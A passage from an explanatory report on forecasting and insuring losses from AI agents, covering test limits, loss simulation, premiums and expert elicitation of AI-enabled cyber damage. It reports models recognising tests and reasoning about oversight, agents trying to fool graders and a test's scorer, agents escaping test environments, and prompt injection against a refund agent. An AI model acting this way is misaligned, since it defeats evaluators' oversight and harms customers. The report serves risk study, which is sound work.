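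Changes to the system are harder to correct for. A new model can make earlier results obsolete, and Pan and colleagues would also retest anything affected by a change to the prompt, tools or workflow. If the company got a new model every three months, it would complete only 50,000 tasks with each and could never collect 3 million clean tasks for one version. Retesting at each release may not be enough. The rate of the typical misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation probably came from changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model.

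Repeated runs can also make a test look larger than it is. If the 3,000 test results came from running 300 tasks ten times each, and every task gave the same result each time, the company would have only 300 independent results. A test with no failures would then be consistent with up to 2,000 failures a year instead of 200.

Assuming that failures are independent can also exaggerate the value of a safeguard. Suppose a second agent checks the first one's work, and each misses 10% of a given kind of error. If they failed independently, both would miss only 1%. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. In the extreme case, the checker would catch none of the errors the first agent missed.

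### Models that recognize tests

A model may also act differently because it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own work and decide which came from tests. It correctly identified 98.9–100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It seems to have based most of its judgments on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

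A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about it while working, but GPT-5.2 often did. It reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% and 76% of runs in the two groups of tests designed to detect misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review by the research institute MIRI, also reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while referring to the instructions that forbid it.

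An agent's belief that it is being tested could bias a forecast in either direction. It may behave well because it expects to be graded and then cause more losses when nobody is checking, or it may take risks it would avoid in real work because it thinks the consequences are imaginary. After a model acted on real systems during a test, the UK AI Security Institute was unsure how far it had believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some failures may also happen only because the test is scored. Faisal describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test in July, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

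In the worst case, test awareness could make a result with no failures nearly uninformative. If an agent recognized 99% of 3,000 test tasks as tests and never failed on those, only the other 30 would provide evidence about its normal behaviour. The rule of three would then allow a failure rate of up to about one in ten. This worst case is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, since an agent that misreads an order number will probably do so in a test as well. It is more relevant to deliberate misbehaviour, such as hiding a failed refund to make a ticket look resolved.

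Replay partly solves this problem because the tasks are real. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. An agent could still notice that a database or payment system was simulated, so a company should check separately whether the agent notices before relying on the results.

### Limiting the cost of a failure nobody has seen

When testing can't establish that a failure is rare enough, a company can limit how much each failure costs. After 3,000 test tasks without a failure, an agent could still fail up to 200 times a year. At $5,000 per failure, that would cost $1 million. If the agent can only issue refunds of up to $50, 200 wrong refunds would cost at most $10,000. These limits make the uncertainty about how often the agent fails matter much less, though they don't reduce it.

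A limit on each task doesn't prevent the same fault from affecting every task. If the agent wrongly refunded $50 on every ticket, the company would lose $10 million in a year. A second limit of $2,000 a day on total refunds would reduce the maximum loss to $730,000 a year, but the company would need staff to handle legitimate refunds above either limit.

Trout and colleagues also describe a "rule of two" for limiting attacks. An agent should have at most two of three permissions: to process untrusted input, to see non-public data, and to communicate externally or make important internal changes. The hypothetical support agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. A malicious message could therefore make it send out private data or money. Requiring a person to approve every refund and outgoing message would guard against this, but would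 also remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

These limits work only if the agent can't change or avoid them. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more authority than an untrusted software account, with separate controls that it can't waive. A payment system that rejects refunds over $50 is such a control, unlike an instruction telling the agent not to issue them. Even separate controls can fail, as they did when agents escaped their test environments in 2026. The company should therefore have its red team attack the limits before using them as the maximum loss in a forecast.

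## Building the distribution of yearly losses

A cap on refunds limits what one failure can cost, but the company has to budget for all of a year's failures together. To estimate how much worse than average a bad year could be, forecasters simulate thousands of possible years and compare the total losses. Banks and insurers call this the loss distribution approach, and they used it long before AI agents existed.

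### How the simulation works

Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, sets out the basic procedure. With insurance terms added, it has five steps:

1. For each kind of failure, draw the number that happen in the year.
2. Draw a cost for each of those failures.
3. Subtract the deductible from each cost and cap the result at the policy limit. (A company that wants its loss before insurance skips this step.)
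4. Add up the costs to get one possible yearly total.
5. Repeat, say, 100,000 times and sort the totals from smallest to largest.

The mean is the average of all the totals. The 95th percentile, which the loss exceeds in one year out of twenty, is the 95,001st total. CVaR at 95% is the average of the largest 5,000.

Forecasters usually model the number of failures with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when it has many independent chances to occur, each with a small probability. They need only the average count, because the variance equals it. Agent A makes 200 serious errors in an average year, so the standard deviation is √200, or about 14, and 95% of years would have between 172 and 228 errors. *Conduct Risk* (2017), a paper on bank losses, calculates the average by dividing the number of past losses by the number of years. A company with a new agent has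 no past losses to count, so it has to use the error rate from its tests.

Suppose the company also assumes that A will wipe the customer database once in 10 million tasks, at a mean cost of $1 million. Nobody has seen this happen, so both numbers are guesses. At 200,000 tasks a year, the company should expect an average of 0.02 such catastrophes a year, or about one every 50 years. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of having none is e^(−0.02), or 98%, in one year and 82% over ten years. Catastrophes add 0.02 × $1 million, or $20,000, to the expected yearly loss, raising it from $1.16 million to $1.18 million.

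### Costs with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when a few extreme values can make up much of the total. The costs of accidents often have a heavy tail, but people's heights don't, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

The most common choice for such costs is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. A parameter called σ sets its spread. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses lognormal costs in its scenarios, with σ set to 1.5 for financial work and 1.0 for coding. If A's catastrophe has a mean cost of $1 million and a σ of 1.5, the median catastrophe costs about $325,000, 77% cost less than the mean, and 1% cost more than $10.6 million.

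The Pareto distribution has an even heavier tail than the lognormal. The chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, each tenfold increase in x divides this chance by about 32. In a lognormal distribution, each tenfold increase divides the chance by a larger factor than the one before.

With the same $1 million mean, the lognormal and Pareto distributions give similar chances that a catastrophe will cost more than $10 million, about 1.1% and 0.6%. They differ much more above $1 billion, where the chance is one in 23 million under the lognormal and one in 164,000 under the Pareto. A company that has never had a catastrophe can't tell which distribution is right. It would go bankrupt long before paying $1 billion, which would limit its own loss but not the losses of its customers.

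The Pareto distribution has infinite variance when α is 2 or less, and its mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less. Trout and colleagues warn that portfolio diversification stops working if tails are heavy enough, because one loss can exceed everything else in the insurer's portfolio. Each new policy then adds more exposure to catastrophe than its premium covers.

Small changes to the tail can greatly increase the estimated loss in extreme years. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) simulated banks with about 1,000 losses a year, ten of them from a lognormal distribution. Raising that distribution's σ from 2.5 to 2.8 increased the smallest bank's mean yearly loss from €15 million to €21 million. Its 99.9th percentile, the yearly loss it would exceed once in 1,000 years, rose from €260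 million to €772 million.

### What changes agent A's forecast

The table gives approximate results for agent A, before insurance, in millions of dollars. Minor errors always cost $40 and serious errors $5,000.

| Assumptions | Mean | 95th percentile | CVaR at 95% | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and serious errors only | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Plus a catastrophe that always costs $1 million | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.66 | 2.23 |
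| Plus a catastrophe with lognormal costs (mean $1 million, σ = 1.5) | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 3.03 |
| The lognormal catastrophe, ten times as likely | 1.36 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| The lognormal catastrophe at its original rate, with an uncertain rate of serious errors | 1.18 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

Without the catastrophe, A's losses are large but predictable, and even the worst 1% of years cost only 16% more than average. Adding the catastrophe hardly changes the mean. It also hardly changes the 95th percentile, because a catastrophe happens in only 2% of years and most of the worst 5% are still years with slightly more serious errors than usual. CVaR at 95% rises by about $350,000 because it averages losses over the worst 5% of years, including the catastrophe years.

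Making the catastrophe's cost heavy-tailed has almost no effect on CVaR at 95%, because nearly all the catastrophe years are in the worst 5% and their average cost is still $1 million. The difference appears only further into the tail, at 99%. A company that reports a single figure for bad years could therefore miss the difference between a catastrophe that always costs $1 million and one that occasionally costs $10 million.

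If the cost of a serious error were 10% higher, all four figures would rise by roughly $100,000. The company can improve its estimate of this cost by studying its own records, but it has no records of catastrophes.

The last row accounts for the uncertainty that comes from the company having observed only three serious errors. Shevchenko treats the parameters as known but notes that uncertainty about them can greatly affect estimates of rare, costly losses. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) includes this uncertainty by drawing new parameters at the start of every simulated year. For the table, the average number of serious errors per year is drawn from a gamma distribution with a mean of 200, and 95% of draws fall between about 41 and 482. The resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which *Conduct Risk* describes as a common alternative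 to the Poisson.

This raises CVaR at 95% from $1.67 million to $2.9 million, a much bigger change than adding the catastrophe made. More testing would therefore narrow the forecast more than a better guess about the catastrophe's cost would. But A's true error rate doesn't change at random from year to year. If it is really 400 serious errors a year, losses will be high every year, with no cheap years to offset them.

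Deductibles and limits have to apply to each simulated loss, not to the average. If the company's policy has a $2,000 deductible and pays at most $500,000 per loss, applying those terms to each simulated catastrophe gives an average payment of about $305,000, because most of the catastrophes cost less than $500,000. Applying the terms to the mean catastrophe of $1 million would give a payment of $500,000. The insurer's expected cost for catastrophes is therefore about $6,100 a year instead of $10,000. The company bears the other $13,900 of the $20,000 expected yearly loss, nearly all of it from the portion of losses above the limit.

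The simulation should also cover many years. In 1,000 years, only about 20 would contain a catastrophe, so one extreme draw could change the CVaR considerably. Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000 years for the 99.9th percentile. *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (2016) also describes extensive simulation as the gold standard. Simulating more years reduces random sampling error, but not the error from a wrong estimate of how often catastrophes happen.

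### Losses that strike everyone at once

So far we have assumed that errors happen independently of each other. Insurers rely on this assumption when they pool customers, since one customer's bad year usually coincides with another's good one. A fault in a shared model breaks the assumption because it can cause losses for many customers at once.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* represents such a fault as a common shock. In any year, there is a probability q that the shock happens and hits every customer. The mean loss per customer is μ₀ without the shock and μ₁ with it. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches:

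q × (1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

The proof splits the variance into two parts. One comes from differences between customers within the same kind of year and is inversely proportional to the number of customers. The other comes from the difference between shock years and normal years. It doesn't depend on the number of customers, so pooling can't reduce it.

Suppose a shared fault has a 2% chance of happening each year and raises the average customer's loss from $1,000 to $50,000. The expected loss per customer is $1,980. The standard deviation of the average loss is √(0.02 × 0.98) × $49,000, or $6,860, however many customers the insurer has. If each customer instead had an independent 2% chance of the same increase, the standard deviation for a pool of 10,000 customers would be about $69.

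In a shock year, those 10,000 customers would lose $500 million. If the insurer charged each customer exactly the expected loss, it would collect $19.8 million a year and need about 25 years of premiums to pay for one shock. The paper also proves that if an insurer's assets per customer stay below μ₁ by some fixed amount, its chance of running out of money can't fall below q as it adds customers. In this example, the insurer faces at least a 2% chance of ruin every year unless it has close to $50,000 per customer.

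To include a shared fault in the simulation, the forecaster first draws whether it happens that year, with probability q. If it does, the forecaster draws every customer's failures from the worse distribution. This is easy to program, but a company's own tests provide little evidence about q because they usually run on one version of one model.

A single fault could affect many deployments at once, because most rely on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Trout and colleagues estimate that three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing infrastructure that agents run on. They cite OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so agreeable that it reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later, but until then every product using that version could have had the same fault.

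Spreading customers across providers reduces the risk only partly. If the insurer's customers were split evenly among three providers, each with an independent 2% chance of a fault, the standard deviation of yearly losses would fall from $6,860 to about $3,960. A bad year would cost about a third as much but happen nearly three times as often.

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why the danger may be smaller than the market shares suggest. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. Backups should work well when a model stops responding, but they are less useful when it keeps responding and starts making expensive mistakes, because developers may not realize they need to switch.

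Losses can also share causes unrelated to the model provider, such as a court ruling that increases the liability of thousands of companies or a flaw in a common tool that exposes all its users. For now, insurers mostly manage these risks by excluding failures of upstream models and limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues consider this reasonable for a young market, but point out that an exclusion is hard to enforce without logs that show whether the model or the customer's software caused the loss.

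### From a loss distribution to a premium

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for an insurance premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. For agent A, under the policy with a $2,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit, the insurer's expected payment is $606,100 a year.

The other terms adjust that amount. The system term covers features such as the agent's safeguards and degree of autonomy, including those whose effect on losses is hard to measure. The sector term reflects where the agent works, since the same mistake may cost more at a bank than in a warehouse. The accumulation term adds a charge for the risk that many customers will claim at once. Dividing by 1 minus the profit margin leaves the insurer with its intended share of the premium.

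Trout and colleagues don't give values for these adjustments. Suppose the insurer sets the system term at 0.9 because the company has good safeguards, sets the sector term at 1.1 and the accumulation term at 1.2, and wants a 10% margin. The premium is then $606,100 × 0.9 × 1.1 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about $800,000.

If the insurer tested the agent with its safeguards switched on, the measured failure rate already reflects them, and a further discount for safeguards counts them twice. Trout and colleagues report discounts in other kinds of insurance of up to about 40% for nuclear plants with better safety reports and up to 25% for companies with excellent cybersecurity.

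The accumulation term may be the hardest to set. In the common-shock example, each customer's expected loss is $1,980, but the insurer needs about $48,000 more per customer to survive a shock. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, it costs $3,840 a year per customer. The accumulation term would have to be about 2.9 to cover both this cost and the expected loss, so most of the premium would pay for capital. Multiplying by a single factor also assumes that customers with higher everyday losses are proportionately more exposed to a shared fault, which may not be true.

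The DataSync premium instead included a charge for bad outcomes equal to 30% of the CVaR. This fraction is called the tail loading (λ). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses simulated portfolios to compare this kind of premium with one that has no separate charge for the tail, like the Agentic Risk Standard's. The paper counts a portfolio as solvent if the premiums from one period cover that period's claims and administrative costs.

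| | No separate tail charge | Premium with CVaR added |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent portfolios, λ = 0.3 | 1.7% | 23.8% |
| Solvent portfolios, λ = 1.0 | 4.5% | 79.8% |
| Customers who buy cover, λ = 0.3 | 31.1% | 14.8% |

Charging for the tail made the simulated insurers much safer, but at λ = 0.3 it halved the share of customers who bought cover. Without a tail charge, the insurer remained underfunded even when it used traces to estimate failure probabilities, and 57.4% of customers bought cover in that case. At λ = 0.3, no combination of settings tested in the paper reached 95% solvency, and the best reached about 43%.

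The simulation gives insurers no capital and no reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), so these percentages aren't forecasts of how often real insurers would fail. European insurers must hold enough capital to cover their losses in all but the worst one year in 200, a standard of 99.5%. Even so, 23.8% is surprisingly low. In the DataSync example, a λ of 0.3 helped make the premium almost twice the expected loss. At that price, the premiums from a large pool of independent customers should rarely fall short of the losses. The paper doesn't separate the possible causes, but it describes its estimates of failure probability as biased by design. If those estimates were too low, the premiums would have been too low as well.

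The CVaR charge is also flawed because it applies even when a customer's losses don't vary. If a customer lost exactly $100 every year, its CVaR would also be $100, and a λ of 0.3 would add $30. Part of the improvement in solvency at λ = 1.0 may therefore come from charging everyone much more. Charging for the difference between the CVaR and the expected loss would avoid charging for risk that doesn't exist.

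### Why bank regulators abandoned their version

Banks have tried using loss simulations to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, human error and failed systems. Operational risk became a separate concern after a rogue trader bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995. Under the Basel II rules, regulators let banks calculate the capital they needed for it with their own models, an option called the advanced measurement approach.

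Peters and colleagues explain that most banks using this option chose the loss distribution approach. These banks estimated frequency and severity for up to 56 combinations of business line and event type, simulated the total yearly loss, and held capital equal to its 99.9th percentile. They therefore had to estimate a loss that happens once in 1,000 years, usually from about ten years of data.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed abolishing the approach in March 2016. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) gives as the main reasons that the models were inherently complex and that banks built them too differently for anyone to compare the results. The Committee concluded that this had increased the variation in banks' calculations and eroded confidence in their capital ratios. It adopted the change in December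 2017, and BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* gives January 2022 as the starting date.

The proposed replacement was a fixed formula based on a bank's financial statements and its average losses over the previous ten years. Many modellers objected. Peters and colleagues simulated banks whose risks never changed and found that the formula could more than double their required capital from one year to the next, because one large loss would raise the average. The formula also ignored scenarios about future risks. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), by staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, argues that banks would no longer be able to hold less capital by managing risk well. These criticisms are reasonable, even though banks had an interest in keeping their own models.

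The comparability problem would apply to agents too. Suppose two forecasters agree that A's catastrophe happens once in 50 years and costs $1 million on average. The first assumes that it always costs $1 million and puts the 99.9th percentile of A's yearly loss at $2.3 million. The second uses the lognormal distribution for the cost and gets $5.0 million. Neither can prove the other wrong, and a company whose premium depends on the estimate has a reason to prefer the lower one.

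This matters less when a company uses the simulation for its own decisions, because it can change one assumption at a time and see whether its choice of agent or safeguard stays the same. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks similarly planned to redeploy their models for Pillar 2, the part of the rules under which supervisors review each bank's particular risks.

A fixed formula based on past losses would work poorly for agents, because they don't have ten years of losses to average. The more measurable half of the forecast is how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes. This is easier to estimate than it was for many bank losses, because a company can run more tests.

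Insurers could agree on common catastrophe scenarios instead of each choosing its own. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to define such scenarios for AI, with estimated losses for a one-in-100 or one-in-250 year, as Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyberattacks. An insurer could then assume the same rate and cost of a wiped database for agents A and B, unless one of them lacked permission to delete the database, and base the rest of each price on that agent's measured errors.

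## Using expert judgement to link test scores to damage

Insurers that agree on a common catastrophe scenario still have to choose a rate and a cost for it, and tests of the agent often can't provide either number. The loss may depend on how many criminals attack, how often they try and how well their victims have prepared, and none of this appears in a trace. Forecasters then have to ask experts to estimate the missing numbers, which is called expert elicitation. The method has a long history in nuclear safety. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a 1990 US study of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts to estimate hundreds of quantities.

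*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, is one of the first detailed attempts to do this for AI. It estimates how much economic damage attackers would do each year if they used AI with given scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. These losses fall on victims anywhere in the world, not on a company that runs an agent, so the estimates matter most to developers deciding whether to release a model and to insurers that cover many possible victims. A company could use the same method to estimate a narrower loss, such as fraud against its own support agent.

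### Four factors that multiply

The method has six steps, and the first is to choose scenarios. Each combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a general type of attack. The attackers range from hobbyists to the best-equipped state agencies. Murray and colleagues kept nine combinations that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI. These include invoice fraud by amateurs, espionage by a leading state, and ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.

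The second step is to divide the risk in each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Moderate changes in all four factors can produce a large change in the total loss. Suppose 100 fraudsters each try 50 times a year to trick the invented company's support agent, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If the fraudsters start using AI and every factor rises by 30%, the loss becomes 130 × 65 × 2.6% × $1,300, or about $286,000. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overestimates each factor by 30% will forecast almost three times the true loss.

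### A baseline without AI

The third step is to estimate how much damage attackers caused before they had useful AI, as a baseline for later estimates. For ransomware against small businesses, Murray and colleagues multiplied 10 criminal groups by 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success, which gives about $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs are products of several guesses. The researchers started with about 700 criminal groups of all kinds and assumed that 200 had the right level of skill. They assumed that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size, and that about an eighth of those fitted the rest of the scenario. That left 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. An attack succeeds only if all nine of its stages succeed, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities for the nine stages to get the overall probability of success.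 If AI made every stage 10% more likely to succeed, the overall probability would rise from 6.4% to about 15%.

### Benchmark scores as indicators

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, measurable quantities that give indirect evidence about a risk. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and the fastest human team's time on each one serves as a measure of its difficulty. BountyBench uses real software flaws that researchers reported for a reward. For each factor, Murray and colleagues picked one benchmark and described an AI system by the hardest task it could solve, assuming that it could also solve all the easier ones.

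Real agents can fail easy tasks and solve harder ones. The best BountyBench agent that the researchers knew of had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added up these ranks to get 113. Since the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, they treated the agent as one that could solve exactly those 14, although it had solved only two of them.

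Some factors also have little connection to the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench, but they note that payments probably don't depend much on either benchmark. An expert guessing how a puzzle score would affect a ransom mostly relies on a general impression of how capable the AI is.

### What the human experts estimated

The fifth step is to estimate each factor at each level of AI ability. SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

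SaferAI first tried this on a single probability, the chance that a criminal group would succeed in developing malicious software. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., March 2025), security experts estimated this chance assuming that a particular Cybench task was the hardest one the group's AI could solve. They did this for five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts' estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

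Of the 20 people invited to the pilot, seven answered every question, and they had only 15 minutes for each task. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question, and the rest disagreed widely. The pilot covered only one of the scenario's six parts, so it gave no dollar figure.

The December study covered a whole scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine of the 43 experts whom SaferAI approached took part. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, led a discussion between the two rounds of estimates. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a later post by SaferAI, reports that studying this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight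 weeks.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. Some experts also seem to have struggled with the task. One gave a value about a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability.

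### Language models as substitute experts

Human studies of all nine scenarios would have been slow and expensive, so for the rest Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a network defender and a malware analyst. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

They compared the two approaches on the scenario that the human experts had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, two quantities that are each 70% too low would reduce the total to 9% of what it should be. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the human experts were right, the results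 for the other eight scenarios are probably too low as well, but there is no record of actual damage to show which group was closer.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated both SaferAI studies with simulated experts from two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz had also worked on the December report.) Again, the models were close to the human experts on probabilities and further away on counts. One of the gaps came from an ambiguous question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted an estimate of the second number, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, which is less than a third of the intended figure. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Human experts could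 misread a question in the same way.

Their results also suggest that five characters played by one model are a poor substitute for five experts. In the first round, different characters on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same character on different models differed by 4.8. After the characters saw a summary of each other's views, the gap between characters on the same model shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models barely changed. Close agreement within a panel run on one model is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right. A forecaster would learn more by running the same questions on several models.

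Simulated experts can do well on questions whose answers can be checked. Lorenz and Fritz had them predict an AI agent's benchmark score from the scores of other agents, and panels from the two models were off by about 5 percentage points on average. The ranges they gave were less reliable, and contained the true score in 39–80% of cases. Predicting one agent's score from those of similar agents is also much easier than predicting how many people will take up ransomware. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, accepts simulated experts as a possible supplement to or replacement for human experts, because so few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk. It recommends putting simulated experts through the same structured process as human ones.

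### From estimates to a range of damage

In the sixth step, Murray and colleagues combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. The network starts with the benchmark scores, which influence the stages of the attack and the other factors, and ends with the yearly damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using Bayesian networks, to decide how much AI risk is acceptable.

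The researchers then drew 100,000 samples by Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random drawing used earlier for yearly losses. Each sample takes all its factors from a single expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. These would be rarer if samples mixed one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage.

The report gives most of its results as ratios, but an appendix lists the simulated experts' values for small-business ransomware. Multiplying the most likely value of each factor, as in the baseline, gives the following totals. "Saturated" means the AI can solve every benchmark task in the model.

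| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.80 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly damage | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

With late-2025 AI, no single factor doubles, but the total is two and a half times the baseline. This estimate is very uncertain. In the full simulation, the 95th percentile with late-2025 AI is $1.75 billion, about 200 times the 5th percentile of $8.8 million. With saturated benchmarks, the 5th and 95th percentiles are $30 million and $2.9 billion.

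These ranges describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, like the uncertainty about agent A's true rate of serious errors, and not how much losses vary from year to year. An insurer that treated $1.75 billion as the loss in a one-in-20 year would misread the result. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extremely costly attacks need a separate model, because experts struggle to account for them when estimating an average.

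Estimated damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose the most for invoice fraud by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's help with researching victims and writing convincing emails. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increases.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated damage fell. One reason was that the simulated experts predicted that current AI would hinder skilled attackers. Another was the distribution that the researchers used for quantities, which has a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. For example, a baseline quantity with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40 has a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 5–15, the mean drops to 10, and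 AI appears to have reduced the quantity by 26%. The simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way, which lowered some factors in other scenarios too, so the count of seven out of nine is less informative than it looks.

### Asking for the total instead

A commenter on SaferAI's post argues that it would be more accurate to describe an AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do in a year. Criminals may attack far more often once an attack becomes profitable, and victims may spend more on defence as their losses grow. Experts who estimate a total can account for both effects, but SaferAI's models assume that the factors are independent and that defences stay the same. If the damage per successful attack doubled and criminals responded by attacking twice as often, the true total would quadruple, while SaferAI's estimate would only double.

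SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked to estimate a total may each imagine a different scenario. A breakdown also shows where the risk comes from, which helps in choosing what to defend. The commenter counters that experts who agree on the parts may still disagree about how to combine them, and that the breakdown then only hides the disagreement. The objection is fair because the experts supplied the inputs but SaferAI chose the formula. SaferAI says it would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to check the model, which would be the best way to settle the question.

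Other researchers have already asked experts to estimate total damage. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, experts estimated the damage if one particular AI capability became widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and their median probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. The second estimate concerns the extreme losses that SaferAI's models handle badly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a much larger Delphi study, in which 272 experts estimated how severe various AI harms, including financial loss, would be over five years. Answers to such broad questions can help to rank risks, but they don't show how a forecast should change when a new model gets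 a higher test score.

Both approaches must also account for safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, because determined users can usually get around its restrictions. They suggest adding a factor, once safeguards improve, for the chance that an attacker gets access to those capabilities. Without this factor, a developer can't use the risk model to estimate how much damage better safeguards would prevent.

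### When the scores go out of date

The "late-2025" column relies on an Anthropic model that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and an OpenAI agent that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The BountyBench score was already old, since the leaderboard had no results for newer models. Progress has been fast since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a cybersecurity task leading models can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI later found that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. Even at a doubling every 4.7 months, the tasks would have become about eight times longer between October 2025, when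 SaferAI ran its last simulations, and December 2026.

The saturated column may therefore be a better guide to current AI than the one for late 2025, but it is the highest level that the models cover. An AI system that only just solves the hardest task gets the same damage estimate as one that is far more capable. SaferAI says it is working on adding other indicators, such as more sophisticated evaluations, analysis of transcripts and records of incidents. However, every new indicator requires new estimates, and a human study takes eight weeks. At the February rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow by about 30% in that time. Forecasters can rerun simulated experts whenever a new AI system appears, which is the strongest practical reason to use them despite their flaws.

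### What published numbers are good for

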